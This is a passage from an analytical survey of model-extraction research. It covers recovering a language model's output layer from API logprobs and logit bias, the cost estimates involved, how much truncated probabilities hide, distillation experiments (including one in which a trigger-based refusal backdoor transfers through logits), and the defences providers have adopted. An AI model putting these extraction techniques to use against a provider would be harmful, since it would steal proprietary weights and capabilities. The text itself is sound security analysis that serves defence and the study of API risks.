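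The counts are slightly below d(d + 3)/2 because the models use LayerNorm, which removes one dimension. For comparison, Carlini and colleagues spent at most $800 to find the width of a GPT-3.5 model.

The jump from $150,000 to $16 million comes more from the API's price than from the model's size. The last row is hypothetical and uses the price of gpt-4-turbo, which is much more expensive than gpt-3.5-turbo. At gpt-3.5-turbo's prices, the greater width would raise the cost of the outputs only about sixfold, to about $880,000, which many companies could afford.

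### Fitting times in years

Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, with one million parameters and a width of 64, and the stretches, rotation and centre of the recovered ellipse closely matched the true ones. Recovering the ellipse at this width takes at least about 2,100 outputs. Their estimates kept improving as they used tens of thousands of outputs, but by less and less, because the small constant in the normalisation causes an error that more data cannot remove. Carlini and colleagues had earlier shown that a similar method worked on Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, but considered it impractical for large production models.

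Finlayson and colleagues estimated the time for larger models by timing their program on ellipses with 8 to 256 dimensions, using 64 CPUs, and extrapolating. They estimated 254 years at a width of 4,096 and 16,167 years at 8,192. Their estimate of 4 years for babbage-002 matches their curve at a width of 2,048, but OpenAI confirmed that the model's width is 1,536. At that width, growth with the sixth power of the width implies between eight and nine months.

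They offer these figures only to give intuition and advise taking them "with a grain of salt." Going from 256 dimensions to 8,192 makes the model 32 times wider, and because time grows with the sixth power of width, recovery takes about a billion times longer. A small error in that exponent would greatly change the estimate.

### Parameter count and depth

Adding parameters to a model doesn't make the ellipse harder to find unless its width also changes, so adding experts alone gives the last layer no extra protection. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, for example, both have a width of 2,880. Each would require about 4.2 million complete outputs and the same fitting time, although one has more than five times as many parameters as the other.

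The parameter count sets a minimum on the number of queries an attacker needs to recover the whole model, because each answer carries a limited amount of information. Carlini and colleagues used this kind of argument to find the fewest queries that could reveal a list of logits from text alone. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each contains 112 billion bits. If none of them were redundant, an attacker would have to see nearly 7 billion tokens, or more than 13 million answers of 500 tokens.

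That is a lot of text, but not an impossible amount, and the minimum grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. No known method comes close to this minimum for a language model. The number of unknowns is therefore a weaker barrier than it seems, and the difficulty lies more in how the layers combine them.

Depth matters because errors carry over from each recovered layer to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer doubled the relative error. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁶, typical of 64-bit arithmetic, would still be below one in a million after 32 layers. An initial error of 0.4 percent, typical of the 16-bit format BF16, would be as large as the numbers themselves after eight layers. The true rate for a language model is unknown. Adjusting all the layers together afterwards, as Zheng and colleagues did with the parts of a single block, might correct some of the errors.

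Depth can also hide neurons completely, as in the 20-layer networks where Ito and colleagues found that the rarest switches became exponentially rarer with depth. They also counted how often each neuron turned up in a search of a million points where neurons switch. The counts were roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs for which the neuron is on. This value is 0.5 for a neuron that is on for half of all inputs and 0.002 for one that is off for only one input in a thousand, so an attacker would come across the second neuron about 250 times less often.

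In a network like this, doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the number of parameters. But if the rarest switch becomes ten times rarer every few layers, doubling the depth squares the number of queries needed to see it. A deep network could therefore be much harder to recover than a shallow one with the same number of parameters.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated measurements of a chip's power use. The number of measurements needed for an accurate copy seemed to grow exponentially with the number of layers but depended little on the total number of weights.

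All this evidence on depth comes from image classifiers, and nobody has measured how the cost of recovering a language model grows with the number of layers. Residual connections could slow this growth.

### Polynomial growth and cryptographic hardness

The work of finding the ellipse grows polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the model's width. Cryptographers want much faster growth. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key, so going from 128 bits to 256 multiplies an attacker's work by about 3 × 10³⁸ while adding very little for the user. Doubling a model's width multiplies the fitting time by only 64, which an attacker could offset with 64 times as much computing power. Doubling the width also roughly quadruples the size of every layer, which makes the model more expensive for the company each time it runs.

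Finlayson and colleagues concede that the difficulty is "only polynomial, far from a cryptographic security guarantee". This matters because they propose using the ellipse as a secret key. A company would share its model's ellipse with a trusted third party, who could check whether a disputed list of logprobs came from that model. Anyone else who found the ellipse could forge such lists. Finlayson and colleagues also cannot rule out a way to produce new points on the ellipse without fitting it.

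Better algorithms could reduce the fitting time. Known methods that don't require the fitted surface to be an ellipse already lower the exponent from 6 to about 5.6, and the theoretical limit for this approach is 4. Assuming the same fitting time at 256 dimensions, an exponent of 4 would reduce 16,167 years to about 16. Nobody knows whether that limit is achievable, and the best known method designed specifically for ellipses still takes time proportional to d⁶.

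More hardware would also shorten the recovery time, since the figures in years are for 64 CPUs. Solving n equations by the standard textbook method takes about 2n³/3 arithmetic operations, which is about 4 × 10²⁰ at a width of 4,096. The largest supercomputers perform around 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they could in principle finish in under ten minutes. At a width of 8,192, they would take about seven hours.

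These times leave out some serious difficulties. At a width of 4,096, the table of equations would take up about 560 terabytes, and doubling the width would multiply that by 16. Finlayson and colleagues could not use GPUs for large ellipses because of memory limits, and the approximations they tried instead were far less accurate. On small models, the general method sometimes returned a surface that was not an ellipse, and rounded logprobs could cause the same problem on large ones. But 16,167 years is an estimate for one program on modest hardware, so we can infer little from it about what a government or a large company could do.

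A proof that recovery is hard would have to rule out every fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Cryptographers usually settle for a conditional proof, which shows that any fast attack would also solve another problem that people have long tried and failed to solve quickly.

Finlayson and colleagues proved a similar result for token rankings, that matching a set of them is NP-hard. Their proof implies a stronger result, that the task is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. They also tried to forge a small matrix, with 128 tokens and a width of 64, by adjusting a random one until it could produce a sample of the original's rankings. They succeeded in three of five attempts with 48 rankings, and generally failed with more than 50. None of the three successful forgeries could produce any of 2,000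 further rankings from the original.

But the proof covers only the worst case. It would still hold if a few unusual matrices were hard to reconstruct and all the matrices produced by training were easy. Finlayson and colleagues know of no result on how hard such problems are on average, and they say that their scheme is not known to be cryptographically secure. The proof also covers only finding a matrix that allows exactly the right rankings, so it doesn't rule out approximating W from rankings, which they were able to do.

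A proof that a language model's weights can't feasibly be recovered would have to show that the cost of recovery grows faster than any power of the model's size. It would have to hold for the weights that training produces, and for approximate as well as exact recovery, since a slightly inaccurate copy is nearly as useful to a thief. None of the work on the ellipse or on rankings comes close to such a proof. Even with one, someone might still be able to learn the function the weights compute.

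## What truncated probabilities and other API restrictions hide

An API that returns logprobs for only the 20 most likely tokens hides how the remaining probability is spread over the other 100,000 or so. The third premise is that restrictions like this hide most of what softmax and model size leave exposed. Truncation does hide nearly all the logits, but the hidden tokens often have little total probability, and the customer still gets the model's text.

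### What remains unknown after the top K

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of ten tokens and its API reports only the top three, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.22 and 0.08. These add up to 0.90, so the seven hidden tokens share the remaining 0.10, which is the hidden tail mass. None of them can have a probability above 0.08, or it would be in the top three. Beyond that, the outsider can't tell how the 0.10 is divided. Two of the hidden tokens might have 0.05 each, or a different two might.

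The total variation distance between two such possibilities is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each token. Here four tokens differ by 0.05 each, so the distance is 0.10. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that this distance can't exceed the hidden tail mass. With a vocabulary as large as a language model's, some pair of possibilities is normally exactly that far apart.

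An outsider learns less from raw scores than from normalised probabilities, which reveal how much probability the hidden tokens have in total. Raw scores reveal only how the visible tokens compare with one another. Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens and the API gives the top three tokens' scores as 2, 1 and 0. At one extreme, the seven hidden tokens have scores so low that their probabilities are practically zero, and the top three have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At the other, all seven have a score of 0, the highest they could have without displacing a visible token. The top three then have probabilities of 0.408, 0.150 and 0.055, and the hidden tokens share the remaining 0.387.

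The total variation distance between these extremes is also 0.387. Nie and colleagues call it U_K and prove that no two possibilities are further apart:

U_K = (V − K)e^τ / (Z_A + (V − K)e^τ)

where

- V is the vocabulary size and K the number of visible tokens, so V − K tokens are hidden;
- τ is the lowest visible score;
- A is the set of visible tokens, and Z_A is the sum of e raised to each of their scores.

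In the example, V − K is 7, e^τ is 1 and Z_A is 11.107, so U_K is 7/18.107, or 0.387. With 100,000 hidden tokens instead of seven, the same three scores would give a U_K of 0.9999, because that many tokens can have a large total probability even if each is very unlikely.

OpenAI and Google report normalised logprobs, so the hidden tail mass is the relevant measure for their APIs. U_K applies to an API that reveals less information than theirs.

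Both measures are about probability, which matters most to someone who wants to imitate the model's text. Recovering the output matrix W also requires the logits of unlikely tokens, so truncation protects much better against recovery than against imitation. Twenty logprobs leave out nearly all the logits, even when the hidden tokens have only 1 percent of the probability. A hidden token's logit could be just below the cut-off or 50 below it.

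### How much truncation hides in a real model

Nie and colleagues measured both quantities on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba with a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. They first trained it further on GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, to give it a skill that the original lacked. They then examined its predictions at 3,200 positions in various prompts:

| Visible tokens (K) | Average U_K |
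|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0.970 |
| 20 | 0.908 |
| 50 | 0.858 |
| 100 | 0.809 |

Showing 100 tokens instead of 20 reduces U_K only slightly. But U_K describes the worst case, in which every hidden token is as likely as it could be. The actual hidden tail mass at K = 20 averaged 0.176, so a customer with normalised logprobs would see about 82 percent of the probability on average and would know exactly how much was missing.

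U_K also varied widely between positions. If the 20th most likely token is a ten-thousandth as likely as the visible tokens together, U_K is 0.94. If it is a millionth as likely, because one token has nearly all the probability, U_K falls to 0.13. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, U_K averaged 0.942 at K = 20.

An observer who must choose one estimate can hedge between the extremes. In the ten-token example, the hidden tokens have between 0 and 38.7 percent of the probability. If only these two extremes were possible, the best hedge would be to reserve about 15 percent for the hidden tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence would then be 0.16 in either case. KL divergence measures how much worse an estimate predicts the model's tokens than the model's own probabilities do, and it is zero for a perfect match.

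The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the error for the real model. At K = 20, no estimate based on one set of unnormalised scores can guarantee a KL divergence below 0.538. To guarantee a divergence of 0.1, U_K would have to be about 0.25 or less, far below its average even at K = 100. The true minimum could be higher, because possibilities between the two extremes can increase the worst-case error.

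Knowing which public model a company started from could narrow the possibilities. If further training raised no hidden token's logit by more than 1, the average uncertainty at K = 20 would fall from 0.908 to 0.492. With a limit of 5, it would fall to 0.752. But the maths training raised at least one hidden token's logit by more than 5 at 21 percent of positions, so an outsider who assumed even that looser limit would often be wrong.

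These bounds also treat every prompt separately. Nie and colleagues proved that collecting more prompts doesn't reduce the average uncertainty if nothing connects the model's outputs. But all the outputs come from the same weights, and the softmax bottleneck is one pattern that connects them. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that an observer who used such patterns might do better, so the bounds don't establish how much protection truncation gives a whole model.

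### Copying a skill from scores and from text

The maths training raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K from 4.0 to 44.6 percent. Nie and colleagues treated those 40.6 points as the company's private skill. They called the trained model the teacher and trained the original, the student, on different kinds of the teacher's output. A student that reached 24.3 percent would have recovered half the skill.

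| What the student learned from | Training text | KL divergence from teacher | Accuracy | Skill recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Wikipedia | 1.037 | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top-K scores, simple matching | Wikipedia | 1.183 | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Top-K scores, closest match | Wikipedia | 0.414 | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| All logits | Wikipedia | 0.032 | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Top-K scores | Maths questions | 0.016 | 8.8% | 11.8% |
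| All logits | Maths questions | 0.010 | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| Teacher's written answers | Maths questions | 0.48 | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| Written answers and logits | Maths questions and Wikipedia | 0.39 | 45.7% | 102.6% |

When the training text was maths questions, the student model learned about 12 percent of its teacher's skill from truncated scores, 56 percent from complete logits and 96 percent from written answers. It needed only 2,000 written answers, each showing the working. Adding logits to these answers raised the student slightly above its teacher, but the difference was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

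Truncation made a large difference to the students that learned from scores on maths questions. The 12 percent may overstate what students learned from truncated scores, since a student with no teacher gained 8 percent from training on Wikipedia. But truncated scores can yield more than 12 percent, because the simple matching method recovered 28 percent with no maths questions in its training text.

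How closely the students matched the teacher was a poor guide to their skill. One reason is that some students learned only from the teacher's scores on the questions. In a question containing "Tom buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils", those scores show which words the teacher predicts next in the question. The multiplication comes later, in the teacher's written answer, which shows every step, but these students weren't trained on it.

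Errors can also build up over a long answer. If a copy chose the right token 99 percent of the time and any wrong token ruined the solution, only 13 percent of its 200-token solutions would be correct. The copy would still look almost identical to the original in a token-by-token comparison.

A third reason is that KL divergence covers the whole list of probabilities, while the accuracy test had each student write its most likely token at every step. In a separate comparison at K = 20, the simple matching method agreed with the teacher on the most likely token 81.0 percent of the time, compared with 75.9 percent for the method with the better KL divergence. The simple method badly distorted the probabilities of unlikely tokens, but this matters little for a student that never writes them.

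The contrast between matching the teacher and gaining its skill is probably weaker than it looks in the table, because Nie and colleagues measured all the KL divergences on Wikipedia text. If maths training hardly changed the teacher's predictions on Wikipedia text, a student could match those predictions without learning any maths. They describe the figures for the students trained on maths questions as sanity checks.

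Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model whose training had raised its success rate at writing short Python programs from 2 to 29 percent. Truncated scores recovered 46 percent of this skill and complete logits 44 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs. Written programs recovered all of it. Truncation therefore gave no measurable protection here, and the large difference in the maths experiment may not be typical.

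The remaining experiments measured only how well students matched their teachers' probabilities. With the simple method, KL divergence fell from 3.15 when the student was given one token to 0.69 when it was given 100, roughly in line with U_K. The better method closed 54 percent of the gap that remained without a teacher on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and 40 percent on one with 3 billion. When the teacher was a larger Qwen model than the student, truncated scores gave no improvement, and even complete logits only reduced the divergence from 0.559 to 0.512. The students in the maths experiment had the same design and starting weights as their teacher, an advantage that someone copying a secret model would not normally have.

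A company has to return written answers even if it truncates the scores, because customers pay for the answers. Where OpenAI offers logprobs, they cover the tokens of the model's answer and come with the text. Truncation can therefore limit only what someone learns from the scores beyond what they could learn from the text.

### The defences proposed in 2024 and their costs

Truncating the probabilities did not protect the last layer while users could also bias the scores. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed several further defences when they published how they had recovered OpenAI's output matrices, and Finlayson and colleagues assessed some of the same ideas. Each defence has a drawback for the company or its customers.

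The simplest restriction is to remove logit bias. All of Carlini and colleagues' methods need it, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to obtain complete outputs from an API without it. But developers use logit bias to keep unwanted words out of an answer, make the output follow a required format and imitate the effects of further training without changing the model. Carlini and colleagues also warned that other settings might leak logits, so removing logit bias might not be a permanent fix.

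A company could instead replace logit bias with a block-list of tokens the model must not write. This would still stop the published methods and let developers ban words. But developers could no longer make a word slightly more or less likely, which subtler uses of logit bias require.

Another compromise is to offer logit bias and logprobs but refuse any request that uses both, which would let customers keep most uses of each feature. OpenAI did something similar in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with a setting that repeated the prompt in the response. The protection is only partial because Carlini and colleagues' method can work without combining the two features, though they found it about ten times cheaper with both. At that ratio, finding the width of one GPT-3.5 model would cost about $8,000 instead of the $800 they spent.

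Removing logprobs has the same weakness if the API still allows logit bias. Without logprobs, Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 queries for each logit, and they calculated that any method would need at least about half that many. Finlayson and colleagues added that most of the queries are needed only once for each model. After someone has found the space that a model's logits fill, anyone with the result can obtain further outputs with far fewer queries.

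In preliminary tests on GPT-2, ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues confirmed that adding noise to the logits makes the recovered matrix less accurate. They used the same noise whenever a prompt was repeated, since fresh noise for each request would be easier to remove by averaging. Noise also makes the API worse for honest customers, who rely on the same numbers. The small errors that companies already introduce by storing weights at low precision don't protect the model. When Carlini and colleagues reduced LLaMA 7B's weights from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, they found the same width with the same number of queries.

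Rate limits could stop a customer from learning as many logits for one prompt as the model has dimensions, but basing the limit on that number would reveal it. The company would also have to keep a record of every customer's requests. Someone could get around per-account limits by opening many accounts, so the company would have to count all customers' requests together, which Carlini and colleagues considered a serious privacy risk.

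Companies could also leave the API as it is and watch for suspicious patterns of requests. This doesn't affect ordinary customers unless the company wrongly flags them. But researchers have often found ways around earlier systems of this kind, and Carlini and colleagues thought that a robust one would have to be better than any then available.

The most thorough defence is to change the model. A company could remove the softmax bottleneck by replacing W with two matrices with a nonlinear operation between them. For this to work, the vector between the matrices would have to be longer than the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, the second matrix would then have more than 10 billion entries, which is more than the total number of parameters in the smallest LLaMA model.

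Finlayson and colleagues also discussed designs that avoid the bottleneck, such as models that read and write single bytes instead of tokens. A byte has 256 possible values, fewer than the width of any large model, so the outputs no longer reveal the width. These models also avoid some problems that tokens cause, such as difficulty with spelling. This is the most expensive defence the researchers considered, because the company would have to train a new model.

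An easier change is for the company to disguise the width of an existing model. It adds columns to W and feeds them random numbers small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. But the original columns of W still shape the outputs.

### What providers offer now

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Neither research team described the changes in detail. Finlayson and colleagues had the impression that OpenAI had left open a route that did not use logprobs and was relying on that route's "extreme inefficiency" for protection.

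Finlayson and colleagues based their 2024 cost estimates on an API that showed five logprobs at a time. OpenAI now allows up to 20, although its API sometimes returns fewer than a customer requests. OpenAI also still offers logit bias, but warns that support for particular settings varies between models, especially newer reasoning models.

For reasoning models, OpenAI goes further than truncating probabilities. The GPT-6 models provide logprobs only when reasoning is switched off, and the strongest of them don't allow that. OpenAI also tells developers to remove temperature settings when reasoning is on. It doesn't list logit bias among the settings to remove, but the GPT-6 models may still not accept it.

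Earlier reasoning models had similar limits. In mid-2025, Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, listed logprobs and logit bias as unsupported for them. A developer in the forum discussion *Temperature in GPT-5 models* reported that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit bias but not logprobs. That fits the idea of never offering the two together, but it is one person's test of an older model.

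Protecting W may not be the main reason for these limits. Microsoft's list also includes the settings that discourage a model from repeating itself, which have little to do with model stealing but might interfere with the long reasoning these models do before they answer. The restriction still hides the logits of OpenAI's strongest GPT-6 model more completely than top-K truncation would.

Google at first gave developers more access through its API. It offered logit bias when Carlini and colleagues began their paper. In late 2024, it limited how many requests for logprobs a customer could make each day, and a developer using Gemini 1.5 Flash reported in *Get logprobs at output token level* that the limit took effect after three requests. In July 2025, Google formally introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, as Dong announced.

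Customers have since reported the opposite trend. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer says logprobs worked for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the service began rejecting the requests as unsupported. Another forum user, J_Kvt, wrote in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither model returned logprobs, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did, and asked whether this was a bug or a decision. A third report, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, concerns Google's newer programming interface, which has no fields for requesting logprobs. These reports don't cover Gemini 4, and they leave Google's intentions unclear.

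Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible API ignores both the logit bias and logprobs settings. Smaller providers can be less restrictive. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, documents an API with fields for logit bias, logprobs and the number of alternatives in the same request.

| Provider and models | Logprobs | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | varies by model |
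| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | up to 20, with reasoning off | varies by model |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI | up to 20 | unclear |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | no, according to customers | unclear |
| Anthropic: Claude through the compatibility service | no | no |
| Weights & Biases | in the API's settings | in the API's settings |

### What honest customers lose

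Google's examples show why developers want logprobs. A company that sorts customer reviews automatically could accept a label only when the model gives it a probability above 90 percent, and could send a review to a person when the two most likely labels are nearly tied. Writing software can suggest the most likely next words. Logprobs can also help developers check systems that look up documents before answering. In Dong's demonstration, the model's average logprob was highest when it had found the right text. A customer who receives only text would have to estimate these probabilities by asking the same question many times.

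Hiding logprobs also makes auditing harder for customers who want to know whether a provider has changed a model without telling them. As described earlier, checking with text alone costs at least about a thousand times as much as checking with logprobs, and is less reliable.

Finlayson and colleagues' more detailed audits, which compare the space that a model's logits fill before and after a change, require complete lists of logits. They suggested that the same comparison might reveal LoRA, a low-compute form of further training that makes only a restricted kind of change to a weight matrix. They saw no need for companies to change their APIs and preferred to view this access as a feature that companies might keep to earn customers' trust.

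A company can offer partial access to its model. With 20 logprobs and no logit bias, customers could still check the model's confidence, get suggestions for the next word and monitor it for unannounced changes. They would lose fine control over its wording, and they could no longer run audits that depend on complete lists of logprobs. Those audits have no obvious substitute, because someone needs the same complete lists to recover W.

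## Copying a model's behaviour without recovering its weights

Estimates of what it takes to recover a model start from its weights. Someone who wants a working copy needs only the function that the weights compute, which can be much simpler than the network itself. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2, then by 3 and then by 0.5 has three weights but only triples the input. A network of ten layers that each multiply by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, with no activation function in between, has 10 million weights but does the same as one matrix with a million entries. An outsider can't recover the ten matrices, but needs only their product to copy what the network does.

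A language model's layers don't collapse like this, because they contain nonlinear steps. Research from 2025 suggests that the model's outputs still roughly follow a simple pattern.

### Prompts against continuations

Imagine a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each way of continuing it:

| Prompt | "hot" | "long" | "very hot" | "very long" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was" | 4 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
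| "The film was" | −2 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| "The summer was" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The numbers are invented. Each entry is the model's centred logit for the last word in the column heading. In the third column, for example, the input is "The soup was very", and the centred logit for "hot" is 5.

The third row is half the first row plus half the second. Someone who knew the first two rows and only the first two entries of the third could work out this mixture and fill in the rest, without seeing what the model predicts after "The summer was very". All the rows are combinations of two basic patterns, so the table has rank 2.

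Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, extend this idea to a whole model. The entry for a prompt h, a continuation f and a next token z is

L(h, (f, z)) = log p(z | h, f) − (1/V) Σᵧ log p(y | h, f)

where p(z | h, f) is the probability of z after h followed by f, and the sum runs over all V tokens y. A model has logit rank d if no such table has a rank above d, however many prompts and continuations it covers.

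The softmax bottleneck guarantees something similar only for the first token after the prompt. Once the model processes "very", it computes a new hidden vector, and the output layer doesn't force the old mixture to hold. With 1,000 continuations, the rank of the table could in principle be 1,000 times the hidden dimension.

Golowich and colleagues proved that a model with logit rank d is equivalent to a simple one that stores a vector of d numbers and multiplies it by a matrix each time it generates a token. The matrix is different for each token and position. A final matrix and a softmax turn the vector into probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a rank of 1,000, this simple model would have 32 billion numbers for every position in the text, but it is easier to learn because everything except the softmax is linear.

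### How closely real models fit the pattern

No real model fits exactly, so Golowich and colleagues measured how well low-rank tables approximate the outputs of several open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 prompts and as many continuations, from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. The singular values of the tables fell off as a power law, usually with an exponent slightly above 1/2. When the exponent is above 1/2, a fixed rank gives the same relative accuracy however large the table grows, but when it is below 1/2, the necessary rank grows with the table. The exponent was 0.536 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 0.374 for a smaller version before any training, so models seem to acquire this pattern during training.

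The relationships between prompts also stayed largely the same when the team replaced the continuations with random sequences of tokens. The team then tried to produce the model's responses to 50 Wikipedia prompts by mixing the logits it gave after unrelated prompts, generating 250 continuations of 15 tokens each. The mixed predictions were closer to the model's real predictions than those from an earlier training snapshot were. This was still true when the unrelated prompts were nonsense, although the match was worse.

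This result is less surprising because, to calculate the mixture for a prompt, Golowich and colleagues first had to query the model on that same prompt followed by other continuations. They expect that a different model could supply the mixture, since the relationships between prompts were similar across models, but they left this for later work.

### Proofs that simple structure makes a model learnable

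An earlier result concerned tables of probabilities instead of logits. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) proved that a learner can copy, in polynomial time, any language model whose table of continuation probabilities has a low rank. These include hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model that moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states. The learner chooses how a text begins and receives a random continuation, but not its probability.

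The main difficulty was that errors can grow with every token. Liu and Moitra avoided this by correcting the estimate at every step, but their correction relies on properties of probabilities that logits lack. Hidden Markov models are also too simple to generate meaningful text, so we can infer little about modern language models from the theorem.

In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (December 2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty proved a similar theorem for logits. Their learner can submit any sequence of tokens and receives the logprob of every possible next token. If the model's tables are close enough to rank d on average, the learner can produce a copy in polynomial time. The total variation distance between the copy and the original depends on the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and how well the low-rank tables fit.

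The proof works because a few rows of a low-rank table contain all the information in the rest. In the example above, the third row adds nothing to the first two. In a table of rank d, a learner's predictions can therefore fail in a new way only about d times for each position in the text, however many prompts there are.

The team tried a simplified version of the method on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. A copy of rank 4,000 produced sentences such as "Once upon a time, there was a big house, where a family lived", but in another story a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper". The samples are readable but don't show how closely the copy matches the original.

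Access to complete logits matters a great deal, because Golowich and colleagues showed that random samples of text are not enough in general to copy a model, even one with a logit rank of 2. Such a model can write a string of random bits followed by one more bit, which records whether a secret selection of the earlier bits contains an odd number of ones. The model only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. But with 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ possible selections, and if the last bit is sometimes wrong, nobody knows an efficient way to find the right selection from samples. Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise and have based encryption schemes on it.

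An API customer has an advantage over someone who has only random samples, because the customer chooses the prompts. But text alone doesn't reveal the logits of unlikely tokens, and these can matter in a mixture of logit rows. A token whose logit is 30 below the top one has a probability of about one in 10 trillion and would never appear in practice. If a mixture scales that row by 0.1, the gap shrinks to 3 and the token's probability rises to nearly 5 percent.

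Golowich and colleagues write that many APIs support queries like the ones in their theorem. The APIs for the strongest models don't, because they return at most 20 logprobs and often none.

### Why the theorem doesn't yet cover real models

The theorem also assumes a much better fit than anyone has measured. It requires the average error of the low-rank approximation to fall as 1/dᶜ, where d is the rank and c is a large constant. Golowich and colleagues measured this error for a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo, using 4,000 prompts and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens, at ranks from 5 to 500. The error fell as roughly 1/d⁰·¹.

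With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the rank reduces the error by only 7 percent, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. With an exponent of 2, doubling the rank would cut the error to a quarter, and the theorem may need an even higher exponent.

The result is a remote practical threat to commercial models, because a polynomial-time method can still take a very long time. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the cube of the vocabulary size is already 10¹⁵, and Golowich and colleagues don't estimate how long their method would take on a commercial model.

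The theorem does more to weaken the argument that size protects a model. The number of weights does not appear in the theorem's conditions or in its running time. A trillion-parameter model with a low enough logit rank would be no harder to learn than a small model with the same rank and vocabulary. Published measurements stop at 7 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the largest models come close to a rank that low.

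### What distillation transfers

Distillation has no such guarantee, but it needs only text, and companies already use it widely. It can also work with little data. In the maths experiment described earlier, a student model gained 96 percent of its teacher's skill from 2,000 written answers, against 12 percent from truncated scores and 56 percent from complete logits. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated them to make 10,750 examples in two languages, then used these to further train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

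A student model can benefit from a stronger one without any change to its weights. In *D-Skill*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) compared how a stronger and a weaker model handled the same tasks, and turned the differences into written advice for the weaker one. The advice closed 75 to 95 percent of the gap between the two models on spreadsheet tasks, simulated household chores and chess puzzles.

How much a student model gains from distillation depends heavily on its teacher. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a teacher with 8 billion parameters scored 88.6 on a checklist for good summaries, and its student, with fewer than a billion parameters, scored 75.1. A second teacher of the same size scored 68.8, and its student scored 56.9, no better than the same small model without distillation.

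### What distillation leaves behind

A distilled student has its own weights and often a different size and design, so distillation reveals nothing exact about the teacher's weights. It also doesn't reliably reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If a teacher gives an answer a probability of 60 percent and its student gives it 99 percent, both will usually write that answer. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* and *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, both from 2026, cite earlier findings that a student can perform well and still disagree substantially with its teacher.

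Behaviour on rare inputs is even easier to miss. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, gave teacher models one of two hidden properties. Some teachers had studied questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Others had learned to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as a particular set of common words, and to behave normally otherwise. The students then learned from the teachers' responses to 3,000 ordinary questions that had nothing to do with either property. These are the averages for four students, with the trigger that transferred best:

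| What the student learned from | GPQA accuracy | Refusals when the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Teacher's text | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| Teacher's logits | 31.1% | 57.5% |
| The teachers themselves | 56.6% and 64.7% | 99% and 100% |

Students trained on text learned some of the science knowledge but almost none of the triggered refusals. A teacher that refuses only when it sees the trigger answers ordinary questions normally, so its text gives a student almost no evidence of the refusals. The logits evidently contain traces of them. Even then the copying was inexact, because the students refused in their own words and never reproduced the fixed sentence their teachers used.

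The 57.5 percent figure is for the most favourable of four triggers, and the four averaged 31 percent. The students also saw the teacher's top 1,000 logits at each step, 50 times as many as OpenAI or Google will show, so an API customer's situation is much closer to the row for text.

The evidence for a gain on GPQA is weaker. The gain was about 5 points, compared with more than 30 for the teachers, which had been trained on the test, and Mansurov and colleagues did most of their training runs only once. But one of the students gained nothing from the text of a teacher that hadn't been trained on GPQA, which suggests that the gain came from the hidden knowledge.

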